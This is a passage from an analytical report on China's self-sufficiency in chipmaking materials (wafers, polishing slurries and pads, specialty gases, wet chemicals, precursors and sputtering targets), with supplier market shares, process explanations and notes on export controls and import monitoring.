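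NSIG says it is the only Chinese supplier of wafers for advanced processes to many of the country's main fabs, but it doesn't name the fabs or the nodes. If this is right, SMIC or another advanced fab may already be using some domestic wafers. But a fab whose only Chinese supplier is NSIG has to buy from abroad to have a second supplier, and few fabs would want to depend on one company for these wafers.

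Eswin supplies TSMC, Micron and Kioxia, and NSIG supplies TSMC and UMC as well as SMIC and Hua Hong. These are demanding customers, but their orders don't show that the wafers are good enough for advanced chips. TSMC, for example, runs many older production lines that don't need its best wafers. The smallest node Eswin specifies is 40 nm, for image sensors.

The gaps NSIG lists extend beyond advanced logic to wafers with extremely low resistance, wafers with little oxygen, those for high-resolution image sensors, and silicon-on-insulator wafers, which have a buried insulating layer. A wafer for a power chip can therefore be as hard to replace as one for a processor. NSIG admits that it trails the five leading foreign makers in approved products, experience and cost. The five are Shin-Etsu and SUMCO of Japan, GlobalWafers of Taiwan, Siltronic of Germany and SK Siltron of South Korea. NSIG's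 annual report gives their share of the world market as over 80% in one passage and over 90% in another.

In May 2026, Shin-Etsu, SUMCO and GlobalWafers raised prices by 5–8% for standard 300 mm wafers and by 18–22% for the best ones, which go into AI chips, according to TrendForce. The shortage is worst in the grades that Chinese companies find hardest to make, but it should still help those companies by pushing fabs to test their wafers.

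### How a slurry and a pad flatten a wafer

While building chips on a wafer, a fab has to polish the surface flat repeatedly. Polishing removes material at a rate of roughly K × P × V, where P is the pressure on the wafer, V is its speed against the pad, and K covers everything else, mainly the slurry and the pad. High spots bear more of the pressure, so they wear down first. Pressing harder speeds up polishing but also makes scratches deeper, so suppliers try to raise K instead.

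The chemicals in the slurry weaken the top few nanometres of the film, and tiny particles of silica, ceria or alumina then scrape the weakened layer off. The pad, usually polyurethane, presses the particles against the wafer. Its pores hold slurry, and its grooves carry away debris. A stiff pad flattens better than a soft one because it rests on the high spots without sinking into the low ones, but it also scratches more because it pushes oversized particles into the surface. The pad gradually becomes smooth and stops working, so a diamond-covered disc roughens it again, which slowly wears the pad out.

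The fab also has to stop polishing at the right depth. A slurry's selectivity is the speed at which it removes one film divided by the speed at which it removes another. Suppose a slurry removes silicon oxide at 200 nm a minute and the silicon nitride beneath it at 4 nm a minute, a selectivity of 50. Polishing 15 seconds too long would remove only 1 nm of nitride, compared with 50 nm of oxide in the same time.

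Because each film reacts differently, a slurry that works on one can be useless or harmful on another. For oxide, suppliers often use ceria, which bonds briefly with the surface and pulls material away. Tungsten is too hard to scrape off cleanly, so the slurry first oxidises its surface. Copper is soft and corrodes easily. Its slurry contains one chemical that dissolves the metal and another that coats and protects it, and the particles strip the coating only from the high spots. A thin barrier layer keeps copper from leaking into the insulator. The slurry for this layer has to remove barrier, copper and insulator at similar speeds, or the copper lines end up sunken or raised.

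### Anji and Dinglong

Anji, founded in 2006, makes slurries. Quartr's *Anji Microelectronics Technology (Shanghai) (688019) Q4 2025 earnings summary* (2026) reports 2025 revenue of 2.5 billion yuan, up 36%, and net profit of 784 million yuan (about $110 million). Slurry accounted for about 2.04 billion yuan of that revenue. Copper and barrier slurries are Anji's oldest strength. Its sales of them for advanced processes grew in 2025, though it did not say which nodes. It also sold a nitride slurry that it had developed with a customer.

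Dinglong makes polishing pads, slurries, cleaning fluids and, more recently, photoresists. Its pad sales reached about 1.1 billion yuan in 2025, and it supplies most of the main Chinese fabs. Its largest rival is Qnity, the electronics business that the American company DuPont spun off in 2025.

| Share of Chinese market, 2025 | All polishing materials (8.2 billion yuan) | Pads only (2.8 billion yuan) |
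|---|---|---|
| Anji | 22.5% | – |
| Qnity, United States | 18.2% | 50.2% |
| Dinglong | 16.8% | 38.5% |
| A second American supplier | 9.1% | 1.8% |
| Fujifilm, Japan | 4.9% | – |

Dinglong paid for these estimates and had some incentive to want a flattering result, but they still rank an American company ahead of it in pads. They also put total slurry sales in China at about 3.5 billion yuan, which would give Anji around half of that market. The foreign companies are therefore still large suppliers. If Chinese fabs suddenly lost Qnity's pads, they would have to replace half of the country's pad supply, and Dinglong would need both the capacity and the approvals to provide it.

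### Has polishing really localized faster?

Chinese companies could make about 60% of the wafers that mainland fabs can start, a larger share than Anji and Dinglong have of polishing materials. But the wafer figure is a share of volume, while the polishing figure is a share of revenue. The wafer makers' share of revenue would be much lower because their wafers are so cheap. The comparison is also unfair because it covers all polishing materials but only the best wafers. Nobody has published the Chinese share of slurry and pads at 7 nm, and it may be much lower than 39%.

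Still, Anji and Dinglong sell profitable products that fabs use in volume, including some for advanced processes. Liao thinks polishing materials are easier to localize because suppliers develop them jointly with local customers. A supplier near the fab can change a formula, watch the results and try again. Each slurry is made for a particular film, so Anji could replace foreign suppliers one polishing step at a time.

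But tailoring can't be the whole explanation, because working with a customer mainly helps a supplier whose product is already nearly good enough. NSIG also develops wafers with its main customers, and photoresist needs even closer tailoring than slurry, yet Chinese companies have barely entered the market for ArF resist.

A head start explains Anji's success better than Dinglong's. Anji had about a decade to work with Chinese fabs before the first large 300 mm wafer projects began, and SMIC still accounted for about 60% of its revenue in 2018. Dinglong started on polishing pads only in the early 2010s, not long before NSIG's main 300 mm subsidiary opened in 2014, but it won more than a third of the Chinese market for them against an American company that once had most of it.

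The loss of American suppliers is the weakest of the usual explanations, because Chinese fabs haven't lost them. Qnity still sells half of the pads. Dinglong's pad sales were already about 300 million yuan in 2021, nearly a quarter of the Chinese market, before the American controls of October 2022. Its sales dipped in 2023, during a slump in memory chips, then rose steeply. Fear of losing American pads probably did help Dinglong, since SMIC was already on the Entity List. Fabs felt less of this pressure over wafers, because none of the five leading wafer makers is American.

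The economics of the two businesses probably matter more than any of this. A slurry maker can start with mixing tanks and a few formulas, and charge for its skill. A wafer maker has to spend billions of yuan before its first sale, then compete with several other subsidised Chinese companies that also urgently need to fill their production lines. Anji's profits and NSIG's losses therefore partly reflect how many Chinese companies entered each market, and are weaker evidence of which company has the better technology.

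Slurry is also mostly water, so shipping it across an ocean is wasteful. At 0.2 litres per polish and 30 polishes per wafer, a fab that starts 20,000 wafers a month uses about 120 tonnes of slurry a month, roughly 85 times the weight of the immersion resist in the earlier example. That much slurry would be easy to notice at a port, but a truck from Anji's plant in Shanghai to a fab in the same city doesn't pass through customs.

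## Can China supply its own process gases and wet chemicals?

China exports two of the most important chipmaking gases, and its chemical companies make ammonia, hydrogen peroxide and the common acids at the purity advanced fabs require. But Chinese fabs still depend on foreign companies for the purest etching gases, most of their silane and many of the mixtures that clean metal wiring. Chinese suppliers have generally done best with single, well-known chemicals that fabs use in large amounts.

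### Gas by pipe and gas by cylinder

The bulk gases are nitrogen, oxygen, argon, hydrogen, helium and carbon dioxide. Nitrogen keeps air and moisture away from the wafers, and a fab uses tonnes of it a day. A gas company usually builds a plant beside the fab, cools air until it liquefies, separates out the nitrogen and pipes it to the fab. A fab typically has one such supplier, on a contract of 15 years or more, according to *中国电子气体产业发展报告* by the Shenzhen consultancy Shenqitou (2025).

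Linde, Air Liquide and Air Products long dominated this business in China. Chinese companies now win many of the new contracts, and Guanggang Gas alone took 41% of the capacity awarded in 2024 for new gas plants at chip and display factories. Older fabs will stay with their foreign suppliers for years, but this hardly affects imports because those suppliers extract the nitrogen from air in China. China still imports most of its helium, however.

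The chip industry uses more than 110 specialty gases, which arrive in cylinders and each do a particular job. Shenqitou estimates that a fab making 50,000 wafers a month, of the older 200 mm size, buys 56 of these gases for about 50 million yuan ($7 million) a year. That is only 83 yuan per wafer, so a lower price alone is a weak reason to change supplier, though the fab can switch one gas at a time.

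### The two gases China exports

A machine that deposits a film on a wafer also coats the walls of its own chamber, and flakes of that coating would ruin later wafers. To clean the walls, the fab feeds in nitrogen trifluoride and breaks it apart in a plasma, an electrically charged gas. The freed fluorine turns solid silicon into a gas that the pumps can remove:

4NF₃ + 3Si → 3SiF₄ + 2N₂

Nitrogen trifluoride is the top-selling specialty gas by revenue, with about a fifth of world sales in 2021. In 2023 China exported 2,545 tonnes of it and imported only 344. The largest Chinese producer is PERIC, a subsidiary of the state shipbuilding group. PERIC's annual report, *2025年年度报告* (2026), gives a capacity of 18,500 tonnes a year and output of 11,055 tonnes. Part of the gap is due to a new plant in Hohhot, which accounts for 7,500 tonnes of the capacity and only started up in 2025. Nata and Haohua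 also make the gas in volume.

PERIC says foreign fabs use its nitrogen trifluoride to make 3 nm chips and are testing it for 2 nm. Its customers include TSMC, Micron and SK Hynix, which could easily buy elsewhere, so their orders are better evidence of quality than orders from Chinese fabs that fear an embargo. But the gas is used to clean chambers, which is less demanding than etching because there is usually no wafer inside. A company that can make gas for cleaning may still struggle to make gas for etching.

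About a quarter of PERIC's revenue comes from abroad. Its fourth-largest customer is Resonac, a Japanese company that also sells chipmaking gases, so some of the gas that fabs buy from Japanese suppliers may well be Chinese.

Japanese competition has weakened. Mitsui Chemicals announced in May 2025 that it would stop making nitrogen trifluoride, and in August an accident at a Kanto Denka plant shut down about 3,700 tonnes of annual capacity. Kanto Denka had made 90% of Japan's output, according to Claims Journal (2025). The memory maker Kioxia expected no immediate effect on production because it had stocks and other suppliers.

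China's other big export is tungsten hexafluoride. The gas reacts with hydrogen on the wafer and leaves tungsten metal, which fills the contacts to transistors and forms the control lines in flash memory. China meets more than 65% of its own demand, according to TrendForce's *Peric Special Gases Drives China's Tungsten Gas Push Amid Memory Boom* (2026). Gas suppliers describe purity by the number of nines, so 5N means 99.999%. TrendForce says 5N tungsten hexafluoride is pure enough for 28–14 nm logic, while logic below 7 nm and flash with over 200 layers need 6N or better. PERIC and Haohua sell 6N gas.

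PERIC sold 1,330 tonnes of tungsten hexafluoride in 2025, about 14% of world demand, which *Tungsten Hexafluoride* (Global Semi Research, 2026) estimates at 9,000–10,000 tonnes. Shenqitou's report gives PERIC 70% global "coverage" in the gas, which can't be its market share and probably means the share of the world's users that buy something from the company.

PERIC's share has probably grown this year, because China has cut off tungsten supplies to the company's Japanese competitors. Tungsten powder accounts for 60–70% of the cost of tungsten hexafluoride, according to TrendForce, and more than 80% of the world's tungsten comes from China. Beijing tightened tungsten exports to Japan in early 2026. Kanto Denka and Central Glass, the two remaining Japanese producers, then warned customers that they would stop making the gas on 1 July. China kept exporting tungsten to South Korea, according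 to Sinolytics' *Targeted cut* (2026).

Reports differ on how serious the loss of Japanese supply is. Global Semi Research says the Japanese exit is permanent and prices have risen fivefold since January. The South China Morning Post reported a planned suspension and a price of over 1,700 yuan ($251) per kilogram, triple that of a year earlier. Global Semi Research also says nearly a quarter of world supply has been lost, but its own figures, 2,200 tonnes out of a world capacity of 12,000, work out to only 18%. Even on the milder figures, foreign fabs now depend on China for this gas far more than Chinese fabs depend on Japanese supply.

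### Etching gases

Fabs etch deep holes in silicon oxide with a plasma made from a gas that contains carbon and fluorine. The fluorine attacks the oxide, and some of the carbon settles on the sides of the hole as a thin protective film. Ions fly straight down and keep the bottom clear, so the hole gets deeper without getting much wider. Hexafluorobutadiene (C₄F₆) has 1.5 fluorine atoms per carbon atom, compared with four in carbon tetrafluoride (CF₄), so it leaves more film and can cut deeper, narrower holes. Fabs mostly etch silicon and aluminium with chlorine or hydrogen bromide.

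Chinese companies make carbon tetrafluoride, chlorine and many other etching gases in volume. In SMM's *Haohua Technology* (2025), Haohua says it has up to 60% of the Chinese market for some specialty gases, but it doesn't specify which ones. Huate, which specialises in gases that contain carbon and fluorine, sells to more than 90% of China's 200 mm and 300 mm chipmakers. It says some of its products are used at 5 nm, but doesn't name the products or the fab. Its chip gas revenue in 2024 was a modest 672 million yuan, so many of its customers evidently buy only a few gases from it.

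Hexafluorobutadiene is the weak point in China's gas supply. In February 2025 Haohua opened the world's largest plant for it, which can make 1,200 tonnes a year, but the gas is only 4N. PERIC's is also 4N, and PERIC was still selling it in small batches at the end of 2025. One Chinese company, Yuji in Quanzhou, claims 5N but can make only 30 tonnes a year. Shenqitou finds that nearly all the gas at 5N and above comes from foreign companies, some of which make hexafluorobutadiene in China, such as Daikin in Changshu and Kanto Denka in Xuancheng.

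Buyers pay much more for purer hexafluorobutadiene. In 2023 a tonne of 3N gas cost about 1.7 million yuan, while a tonne of 5N gas costs over 4 million. Haohua's large plant therefore helps China's advanced fabs less than its size suggests, unless the company can purify the gas further.

### Doping gases and silane

Chinese suppliers now deliver arsine, phosphine and boron trifluoride to fabs in volume, and Nata is the leading Chinese producer of the first two. Fabs use these gases to dope silicon, which changes how it conducts. A machine breaks the gas into ions, selects the needed ions by mass with a magnet, and fires them into the wafer. Arsine can kill at a few parts per million, so suppliers often store it in a porous solid at less than atmospheric pressure. If the cylinder leaks, air flows in instead of arsine flowing out.

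China's capacity to produce silane, which supplies silicon for thin films, is a poor guide to how well it can supply its own chip fabs. Its silane industry is huge, but nearly all of it serves makers of solar cells and displays. Chip fabs used only about 300 tonnes in 2024, less than 2% of Chinese demand, and bought most of it abroad. Henan's Silane Technology, one of the largest Chinese producers, ran at 44% of capacity that year and could have made enough for every fab in the country. But a fab takes two to three years to approve a new silane, and even a successful supplier would win only a tiny market.

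Some companies that started in solar also supply chipmakers. Solar and LED makers use almost all of China's ultrapure ammonia gas, but Jinhong also sells it to the chipmakers SMIC and SK Hynix, along with nitrous oxide, which fabs use to grow insulating films.

### What does a laser maker's approval prove?

The gas in a KrF laser is mostly neon, with a little krypton and fluorine. An electric discharge briefly joins krypton and fluorine atoms into molecules, which give off ultraviolet light as they break apart. An ArF laser works the same way, with argon instead of krypton. The fluorine slowly reacts with the inside of the laser, so the fab has to keep replacing the gas. A poor mixture can make the light unstable or damage the laser, so fabs prefer gases approved by the laser's maker. That is usually ASML's subsidiary Cymer or Gigaphoton of Japan.

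Huate's *2025 年度环境﹑社会和治理 (ESG) 报告* (2026) calls the company the only Chinese gas company with several laser mixtures approved by both ASML and Gigaphoton. That looks out of date, since Shenqitou lists two mixtures from Kaimeite with both approvals. PERIC received both approvals in 2025 for a mixture of argon, xenon and neon. Gigaphoton also approved PERIC's krypton-neon mixture. A laser also needs a mixture containing fluorine. PERIC makes some, but its annual report mentions no approvals for them.

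An approval lets a supplier compete for orders but doesn't guarantee them. Kaimeite earned just 12 million yuan ($1.7 million) from all its specialty gases in 2024. The approvals would also matter less in an embargo, because a Chinese fab that lost Cymer's support would have no warranty to protect and could use any gas mixture that worked.

Shenqitou puts China's self-sufficiency in specialty gases for chips at under 25%. China exports nitrogen trifluoride, but Chinese companies make only about 20–30% of the types of gas that chip fabs need. PERIC acknowledges in its annual report that Chinese specialty gas companies as a group trail Linde, Air Liquide and Taiyo Nippon Sanso in range and in products for advanced chips. A fab can't replace a missing etching gas with extra cleaning gas such as nitrogen trifluoride, so adding a few dozen low-volume gases would help China more than making another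 few thousand tonnes of nitrogen trifluoride.

### How pure is G5?

Wet chemicals have their own purity scale. SEMI writes a separate standard for each chemical, but the industry commonly sums them up in five grades:

| Grade | Most of any one metal allowed | Typical feature size on the chip |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | 1 part per million | Above 1.2 micrometres |
| G2 | 10 parts per billion | 0.8–1.2 micrometres |
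| G3 | 1 part per billion | 0.2–0.6 micrometres |
| G4 | 100 parts per trillion | 90–200 nm |
| G5 | 10 parts per trillion | Below 90 nm |

If a 10-micrometre film of hydrogen peroxide dried on a wafer and left all its iron behind, G3 peroxide would leave about 12 billion iron atoms per square centimetre, roughly the level at which fabs become concerned. G5 peroxide would leave about 120 million.

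Advanced fabs require at least G5, but a chemical that meets it may still be unsuitable, because the leading fabs set tighter limits for some metals and also limit particles, which G5 barely covers.

### Acids, ammonia and peroxide

Fabs use the common wet chemicals in a few standard combinations. A mixture of sulfuric acid and hydrogen peroxide is a very strong oxidiser that removes leftover resist. A mixture of ammonia, hydrogen peroxide and water lifts particles off the surface. Hydrofluoric acid dissolves silicon oxide but barely etches the silicon underneath. Hot phosphoric acid removes silicon nitride, which makes it especially important for flash memory.

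Chinese companies say they can make all the main wet chemicals at G5 or close to it. Crystal Clear, in Suzhou, makes G5 hydrogen peroxide, ammonia and sulfuric acid, the last with technology from Japan's Mitsubishi Chemical. Grandit makes hydrofluoric, sulfuric and nitric acid. Jianghua has a wide range, including some G5 products, but also sells a lot to display makers and older fabs.

Xingfu, in Hubei, is the clearest commercial success. Before its stock market listing in January 2025, it estimated its share of the Chinese chip market at about 70% for phosphoric acid and 30% for sulfuric acid. Xingfu's *2025年年度报告摘要* (2026) records a net profit of 207 million yuan (about $29 million) for 2025. Revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was 37% higher than a year earlier, which Xingfu's first-quarter report attributes mainly to higher output and sales.

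The evidence that advanced fabs use these chemicals is good for some and thin for others. Do-Fluoride, a fluorine company in Henan, began selling G5 hydrofluoric acid to TSMC in 2022. Xingfu, Grandit and Crystal Clear sell to SMIC or the big memory makers. But suppliers rarely disclose which cleaning steps their products are used in. A fab could use Chinese sulfuric acid to strip resist from coarse layers and keep a Japanese or Taiwanese brand for the steps just before it builds the transistors.

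Other countries also depend on China for hydrofluoric acid. The blog post *Samsung and SK hynix face a hydrofluoric acid cost shock from China* (Borecraft, 2026) estimates that South Korean producers get around 90% of their raw material from China. If that is right, when South Korea replaced Japanese acid after 2019, it partly shifted its dependence to China, one step up the supply chain.

### Why fabs buy their acid nearby

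Sulfuric acid is cheap, corrosive and awkward to ship. If chip-grade acid sells for 5,000 yuan a tonne and it costs 2,000 yuan to send a tonne from Japan in specially lined tanks that go back empty, shipping would raise the price by 40%. The same 2,000 yuan would add only 0.05% to the price of a tonne of 5N hexafluorobutadiene.

Long journeys also spoil the product. Hydrogen peroxide slowly breaks down into water and oxygen, and traces of metal speed this up. The oxygen builds up pressure, so the containers need vents. Ammonia escapes from its solution as gas. All of these liquids can pick up metal from tanks, valves and hoses, and a tonne of G5 acid can contain at most 10 micrograms of iron, the amount in a speck 0.13 mm across.

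China has plenty of cheap raw material for a local industry. Liao attributes the fast progress in wet chemicals partly to the country's vast ordinary chemical industry, which has engineers and experience building large plants. Foreign companies have the same reasons to produce in China. Germany's Evonik and its Chinese partner Fuhua have built a plant in Sichuan that will purify up to 20,000 tonnes of industrial peroxide a year for solar, chip and other customers, according to Polymerupdate (2026).

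The Chinese government doesn't seem worried that its fabs will run short of electronic-grade sulfuric acid. ITA Beijing Office's *Newsletter Chemical & Pharmaceutical* (2026) reports that the government exempted this grade when it announced broad limits on sulfuric acid exports starting in May 2026. It probably would not have done so if it expected a shortage at home.

### Formulated cleaners and etchants

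Formulated products are mixtures, and their makers keep the recipes secret. For example, after a fab etches a hole down to a copper wire, it has to remove a crust of polymer and metal compounds without attacking the copper or the insulator around it. The remover may contain a solvent, a fluoride, water and an additive that protects the copper. A laboratory can measure the iron in sulfuric acid within hours, but a fab has to process wafers with a remover to find out whether it leaves the wiring intact, and some damage shows up only in long reliability tests.

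Flash memory is another example. Its makers stack alternating films of oxide and nitride, dissolve the nitride with hot phosphoric acid and fill the gaps with tungsten. The dissolving nitride releases silica, which can settle on the oxide and block the narrow gaps. Suppliers add ingredients to the acid to prevent this, so flash makers need more than pure phosphoric acid.

Foreign companies such as Entegris, Merck and Qnity are still strong here, but Chinese companies are growing. Anji earned about 460 million yuan in 2025 from products other than slurry, mainly cleaners, strippers and plating chemicals. Shanghai Sinyang's etching fluids are also selling fast. As with slurry, a supplier can win business one process step at a time, so these products should localize faster than ArF resist but more slowly than plain acids.

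An embargo would therefore affect each product very differently. These are rough judgements for a fab making 7 nm chips, assuming that every foreign-owned supplier stopped selling:

| Product | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Nitrogen, oxygen and argon | Little, if Chinese staff kept foreign-owned plants running |
| Nitrogen trifluoride and tungsten hexafluoride | Very little |
| Common acids, ammonia and peroxide | Some lost yield while the fab replaced foreign brands at critical steps |
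| Doping and laser gases | Months of hurried testing, with enough Chinese supply |
| Silane | A risky switch to Chinese gas that few fabs have approved |
| Hexafluorobutadiene at 5N or better | A serious shortage |
| Formulated cleaners and etchants | Serious on some layers, depending on the recipe |

A treaty verifier who watches imports would learn little from the products that a fab uses by the tonne, because most of them never cross a border. High-purity hexafluorobutadiene and foreign cleaning mixtures would be better to watch. Even then, the verifier would need sales records from Daikin's and Kanto Denka's Chinese plants as well as customs records, since gas made in Changshu can be trucked to a Shanghai fab without passing through customs.

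## Can China supply the precursors and metal targets used to deposit films?

China does well in sputtering targets, the blocks of metal that fabs use to coat wafers. Its largest target maker, KFMI in Zhejiang province, sells them to TSMC and SK Hynix. China is further behind in precursors, the chemicals that react on the wafer to leave a film. The strongest Chinese-owned supplier, Yoke, entered the business by buying a South Korean company, UP Chemical.

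### Growing a film from gas

In chemical vapor deposition, the wafer sits on a hot plate in a vacuum chamber while a precursor and usually a second gas flow over it together. They react on the hot surface, and the film keeps growing until the fab shuts off the gas. The process is fast and works well on fairly flat surfaces. But in a deep, narrow hole, more gas reaches the top than the bottom, so the film grows thicker near the top and can seal the hole before it is filled.

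Atomic layer deposition avoids this by keeping the two gases apart. Fabs use it, for example, to deposit hafnium oxide, the insulator between a transistor's gate (the electrode that switches it) and the silicon. Older transistors used silicon dioxide, but too much current leaked through once chipmakers had thinned it to about 1.2 nm. Hafnium oxide is a "high-k" material, meaning it has a high dielectric constant, k. A film of thickness t gives the gate as much control over the transistor as a layer of silicon dioxide 3.9 × t / k thick. With a k of about 20, 2 nm of hafnium oxide gives as much control as 0.4 nm of silicon dioxide and lets much less current through.

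One precursor for this film, CpHf, is a hafnium atom with three nitrogen-containing groups and a ring of five carbon atoms attached. The machine repeats four steps:

1. It lets in CpHf vapor. Pairs of oxygen and hydrogen atoms cover the wafer's surface. Some of the nitrogen groups react with them and break off, and the hafnium bonds to the oxygen. CpHf does not react with itself, so the reaction stops once it has used up the available sites.
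2. Argon flushes out the leftover vapor.
3. Ozone burns off the ring and the remaining groups, leaving oxygen and a fresh surface.
4. Argon flushes the chamber again.

Each cycle adds less than 0.1 nm, so a 2 nm film takes more than 20 cycles. But the film is as thick at the bottom of a hole as at the top, as long as the vapor has time to reach the bottom.

### What a precursor has to do

CpHf must react only at the wafer's surface. The fab heats the liquid until enough of it evaporates, then carries the vapor to the chamber through heated pipes. If the molecule breaks down on the way, it leaves particles and too little of it reaches the wafer. If it breaks down on the wafer before the ozone arrives, the film keeps growing and becomes uneven.

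The carbon ring helps CpHf withstand more heat than older hafnium precursors that have only nitrogen groups. But the ring is harder to remove, and carbon left in the film can let current leak. Hafnium is also difficult to purify because its ore always contains zirconium, which reacts almost identically.

Liao thinks precursors are especially hard to localize because the supplier has to understand the deposition machine and the fab's process as well as the chemistry. A company can make a very pure molecule and still fail if the machine can't deliver it steadily.

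Some precursors are easier to make, including tungsten hexafluoride, which China exports, and dichlorosilane, the gas in the trade dispute with Japan. China is weak mainly in metal-organic compounds such as CpHf and in newer silicon compounds.

### Why newer chips need more of them

The South Korean company SK ecoplant says demand for precursors is rising because of smaller features and stacked designs. Its SK trichem business claims the world's largest capacity for CpHf.

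Stacking can greatly increase the amount of film needed to make flash memory. The wall of a round hole has 4h/d times the area of its mouth, where h is the depth and d the width. Lining the wall of a hole 100 nm wide and 6 micrometres deep therefore takes 240 times as much film as covering its mouth would. Flash makers also have to deposit every layer of the stack, so doubling its height roughly doubles the film needed for both the layers and the hole linings.

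DRAM makers line tall, narrow capacitors with zirconium oxide or similar films. In advanced logic, the gate wraps around thin fins or sheets of silicon, which only atomic layer deposition can coat evenly. Chinese logic fabs also need extra silicon precursor for sidewall-based multipatterning.

The quantities can still be tiny. A 2 nm film of hafnium oxide on a flat 300 mm wafer requires about 2.5 milligrams of CpHf. If 5% of the precursor ends up in the film, a fab that starts 20,000 wafers a month would use about 12 kg a year for its gates. That amount would fit in a few small cylinders and would be far too small to stand out in customs totals.

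### Yoke and UP Chemical

Yoke, in Jiangsu province, used to make mainly flame retardants. A Chinese group that included Yoke bought UP Chemical in 2016, and Yoke took full control in 2018. The acquisition gave Yoke high-k and silicon precursors and a long relationship with SK Hynix. Yoke now also supplies CXMT and YMTC.

Yoke's annual report, *2024 年年度报告* (2025), lists a precursor capacity of 450 tonnes a year, with 74% in use and no expansion under construction. Yoke could therefore have made about a third more precursor than it did. The company's total revenue rose 45% to 6.9 billion yuan ($970 million), but that includes flame retardants, display materials and insulation for gas tankers, so it is a poor guide to the precursor business.

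The report doesn't break down the 450 tonnes by molecule or country, but its patent list gives some idea of what Yoke is working on. Of 111 entries for electronic materials, many of them about display resists, only about six concern deposition precursors. These cover hafnium oxide, zirconium oxide, a mixture of the two, a niobium compound and ways of making metal precursors, and all date from 2023 or 2024. The list appears to leave out UP Chemical's own patents, so it understates what the group holds.

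Yoke's half-year report for 2025 still lists UP Chemical as one of its companies, along with semiconductor-materials subsidiaries in South Korea and Jiangsu. Yoke has been expanding production in Jiangsu, which matters more for China's security of supply than who owns the Korean plant. As with Lumina, the Chinese-owned maker of mask blanks, South Korean customs can record UP Chemical's shipments to China, and Seoul could block them. Yoke would then have to make the same molecules in China and get fabs to approve them.

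### Nata and the smaller suppliers

Nata, which also makes ArF resist and doping gases, supplied the LED industry before it made precursors for chips. LED makers grow crystals from metal-organic vapors such as trimethylaluminium, which is also the standard precursor for aluminium oxide in atomic layer deposition. Nata therefore already knew how to purify and ship liquids that catch fire in air. In 2020 it bought 19 patents on silicon precursors from a DuPont subsidiary, which gave it a legal right to make molecules it might otherwise have had to avoid.

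Nata reports its LED and chip precursor sales together, so its accounts don't show how much it sells to chip fabs. There is also no good public evidence that its high-k products have replaced foreign ones in advanced chips.

Hengkun sells tetraethyl orthosilicate, an older liquid precursor used to deposit silicon dioxide. Andekeming, which specialises in precursors, is based in Hefei, the same city as CXMT. Being close should make joint testing easier, but it doesn't establish which layers CXMT has approved Andekeming's precursors for.

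### What makes a good target

Sputtering is chemically simpler, since the same metal that leaves the target lands on the wafer. To make copper wiring, for example, a fab sputters a thin barrier of tantalum into the trenches, then a thin "seed" layer of copper or copper-manganese, and fills the rest by plating. The manganese helps keep the copper from drifting.

Any impurity in the target can end up in the film, so copper targets for advanced chips are usually about 99.9999% pure. Even traces of uranium or thorium are a problem, because their radiation can flip bits in memory chips.

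A pure block of metal can still make a bad target if its grains, the small crystals that make up the metal, are large or vary in orientation across the target. Atoms fly off more easily in some directions than others, depending on how each grain is oriented, so the target wears unevenly and the film is thicker in some places. The target maker controls grain size and orientation by forging, rolling and heating the metal, and each metal needs its own sequence of these steps.

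The maker then bonds the target to a water-cooled backing plate. The argon ions heat the target with many kilowatts of power, and a gap in the bond creates a hot spot, which can warp the target or make it eject droplets of metal onto the wafer.

A fab uses few targets. Coating a 300 mm wafer with 50 nm of copper takes about 0.03 grams. If half the sputtered metal misses the wafer and the fab replaces each target after it loses 5 kg, one target is enough for about 80,000 coatings. At ten coatings per wafer, a fab that starts 20,000 wafers a month would need about 30 copper targets a year. A fab can also store targets for years, so its purchases would be a poor guide to what it was making.

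### KFMI and Grikin

KFMI, also called Jiangfeng Electronics, began making targets in 2005. Grikin belongs to Grinm Advanced Materials, a listed company under a state-owned metals group. The Grikin revenue and growth figures below are Grinm's totals for thin-film materials, which are mostly targets.

| | KFMI | Grikin |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, 2025 | 2.85 billion yuan ($400 million) | 2.29 billion yuan ($320 million) |
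| Growth | 22% | 44% |
| Main metals | Aluminium, titanium, tantalum, copper | Copper alloys, cobalt, tantalum, nickel-platinum |
| Foreign customers | TSMC, UMC, SK Hynix | A leading global chipmaker and a South Korean memory business, both unnamed |

KFMI's target sales rose 40% to 2.3 billion yuan in 2024, but its growth has slowed since then, according to Yicai Global's *China's KFMI, Japan's Ulvac Explore Pact on Flat-Panel Display Materials*. KFMI also makes parts for chipmaking machines. Its total profit was about 500 million yuan ($70 million), according to Jiangfeng Electronics' *Summary of the 2025 Annual Report*.

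KFMI offers metal targets for nodes from 90 nm to 3 nm. No Chinese fab makes 3 nm chips, so any volume sales at that node must be to customers such as TSMC. These customers could easily buy Japanese targets instead, so such sales, like those of PERIC's cleaning gas, are good evidence of quality. However, KFMI doesn't say which of TSMC's production lines use its targets.

KFMI is still far behind the market leader, the Japanese company JX. KFMI's *向特定对象发行股票预案（修订稿）* (2025), a plan to sell new shares, puts JX's share of the world market at over half. It also cites a forecast that the market will reach 25.1 billion yuan ($3.5 billion) in 2027. KFMI's 2025 sales equal about 11% of that, so its share is probably around a tenth. The share could be a little higher, since the market was smaller in 2025, or lower, since some of KFMI's targets are used in displays rather than chips.

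To narrow the gap, KFMI wants to spend 350 million yuan ($49 million) on a plant in Gumi, South Korea, that can make 12,300 targets a year. It would serve SK Hynix and Samsung, while KFMI's plants in China concentrate on domestic customers.

Grikin relies more on domestic customers and is advancing quickly. Grinm's *2025 年年度报告* (2026) reports that customers tested 182 targets during the year, and that 107 of them passed and went into volume sales. Grikin's copper-manganese target for 300 mm wafers passed a leading global chipmaker's tests, and makers of flash and DRAM began using its tantalum targets in large quantities. It has delivered tungsten targets only in small quantities. Grinm earned 596 million yuan abroad across all its businesses, so exports can't have exceeded about a quarter of its thin-film sales.

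Together the two companies sold more than 5 billion yuan of these products in 2025, while China's entire market for chip targets was 3.7 billion yuan in 2024. The companies' sales include exports and products for other industries, so they don't show that China can do without imports. KFMI says domestic supply is still short of the 70% that the government wanted by 2020, and Grinm says restrictions on imported equipment and raw materials are holding the industry back.

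### Why have targets done better?

Patents explain part of the difference. Nobody can patent copper or tantalum, so KFMI could sell the same metals as JX if it found its own way to process them. A precursor maker can patent the molecule itself or its use in a film, and a fab that has built its process around that molecule can't easily switch to another.

Fabs can also check a target more thoroughly than a precursor before using it. They can measure its impurities, look at its grains under a microscope and use ultrasound to find gaps in its bond to the backing plate. A precursor's worst faults may appear only when a particular machine uses it to coat the bottom of a deep hole. Fabs still have to test targets on wafers, and Grikin's long list of products in testing shows how much work that is.

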